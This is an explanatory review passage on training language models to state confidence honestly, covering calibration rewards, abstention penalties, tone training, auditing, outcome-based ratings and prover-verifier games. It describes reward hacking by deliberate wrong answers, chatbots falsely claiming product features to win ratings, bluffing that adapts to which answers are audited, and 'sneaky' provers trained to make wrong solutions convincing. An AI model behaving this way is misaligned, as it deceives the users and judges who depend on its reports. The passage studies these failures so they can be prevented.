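Used alone, the Brier score has a loophole. A model can give a wrong answer on purpose, claim 0 percent confidence and incur no penalty. The point for correctness closes this loophole, because a model that states its confidence honestly then expects

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This is never less than the 0 points for a deliberate error, and it is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

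However, this balance depends on the size of the Brier penalty. If a developer doubles the penalty, the expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On a question that the model has a 40 percent chance of getting right, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.08, which is lower than the reward of 0 for a deliberate error.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which reward schemes allow this and trained small models with several of them. With the Brier score alone, or a similar logarithmic score, one model's accuracy fell to almost zero on every set of questions. With the doubled penalty, accuracy on one set of questions about texts was 53 percent on easy questions and 10 percent on hard ones, compared with 63 and 21 percent after training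 on correctness alone. The model had mostly given up on the questions it was least likely to get right, as the theory predicts. The same scheme barely affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to zero on another. Damani and colleagues' scheme, which the theory classes as safe, kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training on most of the sets.

A safe scheme may still teach a model little, because the model learns only from the confidence levels it tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 50 percent for fewer than 5 percent of their answers. When the researchers trained one of these models with Damani and colleagues' reward, its calibration error fell but its discrimination did not improve, making it more like the advisor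 who claims 60 percent every time.

Damani and colleagues' own model did get better at discrimination. They started from a model with no earlier training in conversation or reasoning, which may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues improved both measures by training the model, before reinforcement learning, on examples with confidence levels spread across the whole scale.

All these methods need questions with known answers. Developers who want models to state their confidence accurately on other questions have to hope that the training carries over, and the results on the six unfamiliar sets suggest that it only partly does. Leng and colleagues tried to avoid needing known answers by retraining a reward model to prefer high confidence on answers raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. This reduced calibration error without lowering accuracy much. But confidence trained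 this way tracks raters' approval, so if raters regularly miss a certain kind of error, the model would learn to express high confidence when it makes that error.

A model's stated confidence may also not match its actions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raises this problem for models choosing actions when the severity of a mistake varies. A judge who sees "60 percent" might wrongly expect the model to hold back when a mistake would be serious.

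### Rewarding a model for declining

A simpler scheme asks for no percentage and lets the model say "I don't know". Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile only if p − λ(1 − p) is above zero, which means

p > λ / (1 + λ)

If λ is 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right, and if λ is 10, when it is more than about 91 percent likely. By choosing λ, the developer decides how reliable an answer has to be before a judge sees it.

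On hard mathematics problems, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent of all questions, but the model declined to answer 34 percent of the questions. With a penalty of 1, it answered 87.6 percent correctly and 6.25 percent incorrectly. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model decline every puzzle.

When Mohamadi and colleagues merely told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, the models still almost never declined to answer. Gemini 4 Argon's 4 percent guessing rate suggests that some newer models decline far more readily, so this weakness is not permanent. Like the Brier score, the scheme needs known answers during training, and the researchers tested it only on models, not on people.

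### Making tone match accuracy

Most answers convey confidence through tone and detail instead of percentages. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models to use these cues more accurately. A speaker model answered trivia questions ten times each, and a listener model decided whether to accept each response. The researchers removed the answer itself from the response, so the listener had to go by how it sounded. They then compared the listener's decisions with the truth and trained the speaker to prefer some outcomes to others:

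1. Best were right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected.
2. Right answers that it rejected came next.
3. Wrong answers that it accepted were worst.

The trained model hedged more when it was likely to be wrong and used more detail and a more authoritative tone when it was right. In a test on 100 trivia questions, human judges accepted 47 percent fewer wrong answers, with no significant fall in their acceptance of right ones. The model had also begun to decline questions it was likely to get wrong, which may account for part of the benefit.

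This is the most direct evidence that training can make the confidence heuristic help judges. The people in the test did not have to learn a new skill, because the model's tone had become a better guide to the truth. But this also makes them dependent on the training. If a later round of RLHF rewarded confidence again, they would have no obvious way to notice that the tone no longer indicated accuracy.

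### Auditing a sample

Even if nobody can check every answer, specialists may be able to investigate some. An invented example shows how this could discourage bluffing. Suppose that a confident tone adds 0.1 to an answer's approval, 40 percent of a model's answers are wrong, and each confident error that an audit catches costs the model 1 point. If auditors check a random share a of the answers and never miss a mistake, then

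average gain from bluffing = 0.1 − 0.4a

Bluffing is no longer worthwhile once a is above 0.25, so auditors need to check just over a quarter of the answers. If they catch only half of the errors in those answers, they have to check more than half of the answers or double the penalty.

A model that can tell its strong answers from its weak ones doesn't have to hedge everything. When auditors check a quarter of the answers, the model gains by sounding sure of any answer that has less than a 40 percent chance of being wrong. If auditors check half, the limit falls to 20 percent. With more auditing, a confident tone therefore implies a higher minimum chance that the answer is correct.

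This is only arithmetic, and it assumes that the model cannot predict which answers auditors will check. If auditors mainly checked easy questions, training could teach the model to be candid on those and bluff on the rest. Audits also take specialists' time, and they don't help when even specialists cannot determine the answer.

### Rating advice after its consequences

People can sometimes learn whether advice was good without a specialist, by seeing how it turns out. A customer who follows a chatbot's bad advice about a television finds out when it arrives, but has usually rated the chatbot by then. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead collected ratings after showing raters a simulated outcome.

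In one experiment, a chatbot advised a customer who had a requirement such as 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, but the customer could not. A language model played the customer, chose whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. In ordinary training, the simulated customer gave its rating right after the conversation. In the alternative method, it first learned whether the purchase met the requirement. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot said two products had 8K resolution when none did. With ratings given after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and real value rose together.

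Liang and colleagues then tested the two trained chatbots on 200 people. They measured value as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that missed the requirement, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on its price.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before people learned the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
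| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

One chatbot gave people much worse advice than the other, but they rated the two almost equally before learning the outcome, so those ratings couldn't be used to pick the better chatbot. The raters in both versions of the training were the same kind of model, so the benefit came from changing when they gave their ratings.

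The theory behind the method allows for errors in the simulation. If the simulator has no access to what the chatbot told the customer, the chatbot cannot improve its rating by making the customer too optimistic. The simulated outcomes must still be roughly right. In this shop, a table of features determined whether a purchase was suitable, but a simulator predicting the results of medical or legal advice might rest on the same misconceptions as the chatbot and confirm its mistakes. Liang and colleagues expect that longer and more complex chains of consequences will need a different kind of simulation.

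### Training for solutions that people can check

In the debate experiments, verified quotations and limits on critics' length restricted how an advocate could influence a judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI instead tried to train a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that is easy to check. To show why this might be necessary, they first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions became long and hard to follow, and people with 45 seconds per solution got slower and less accurate at judging them.

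Their alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

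The next verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions and learns to detect them. The helpful prover has to write in a way that is hard to imitate in a false solution.

Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before training, and far more of them were correct. This is encouraging because the training used verdicts from a small model instead of from people. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, although the researchers warn that this part of the human test may have been flawed. If this finding holds up, the same game can also train a model to mislead people.

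Training a model to write checkable solutions makes it less accurate, which Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the checkable model solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for the one trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee avoided this loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. As in the original game, the second model also practises a sneaky role, in which it is rewarded for making wrong answers convincing. In its faithful role, it gains nothing by doing so. In their experiments with small models, the pair scored 56.9 percent and the solver alone 57.0. A single model trained in roughly the original way scored only 22.3 percent, but it had no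 chance to reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered its score. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

The problem seems to remain in more recent models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two weak models the opening part of a stronger model's correct reasoning and recorded whether they could finish the problem. Across 12 strong models, reasoning from the more accurate ones tended to help the weak models less (correlation −0.39). This is a loose tendency, since the most helpful reasoning came from Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the more accurate models. The test also measures what helps a weak model continue, which may differ from what helps a person find an error.

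### Making judges think before accepting

Designers can also try to change the judge's behaviour. Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by having them decide for themselves first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave their lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same study for a link between overreliance and a low "need for cognition", meaning little enjoyment of effortful thinking. A company that follows its users' ratings would probably remove these designs, and an employer who paid raters by the answer would give them a reason to rush the extra thinking.

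Asking judges for their own answer first could also make them reject correct AI answers along with wrong ones, because judges in advice experiments gave advice too little weight once they had an opinion to defend.

Warnings and highlights take less effort from people, but the evidence for them is mixed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from pictures. It tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that hinted at an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, because people who become warier of all advice also reject good advice. In some conditions, people grew more confident after relying on the AI badly. *PaperTrail* (2026)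 reports that the highlighting and the hints often took people extra time.

Another large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), found that highlighting can even backfire. Marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more. Showing uncertainty about the relations between parts of an answer did not raise agreement, but people clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the AI's stated uncertainty as a substitute for checking. A checklist that told judges to open a source might avoid this, but neither experiment tested one.

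Sources that people can verify have worked better. In an earlier study summarised in *PaperTrail*, they reduced reliance on the model when it was wrong and supported reliance when it was right, whereas explanations tended to increase reliance in both cases. Unlike a warning, a source lets a doubtful judge check whether the doubt is justified.
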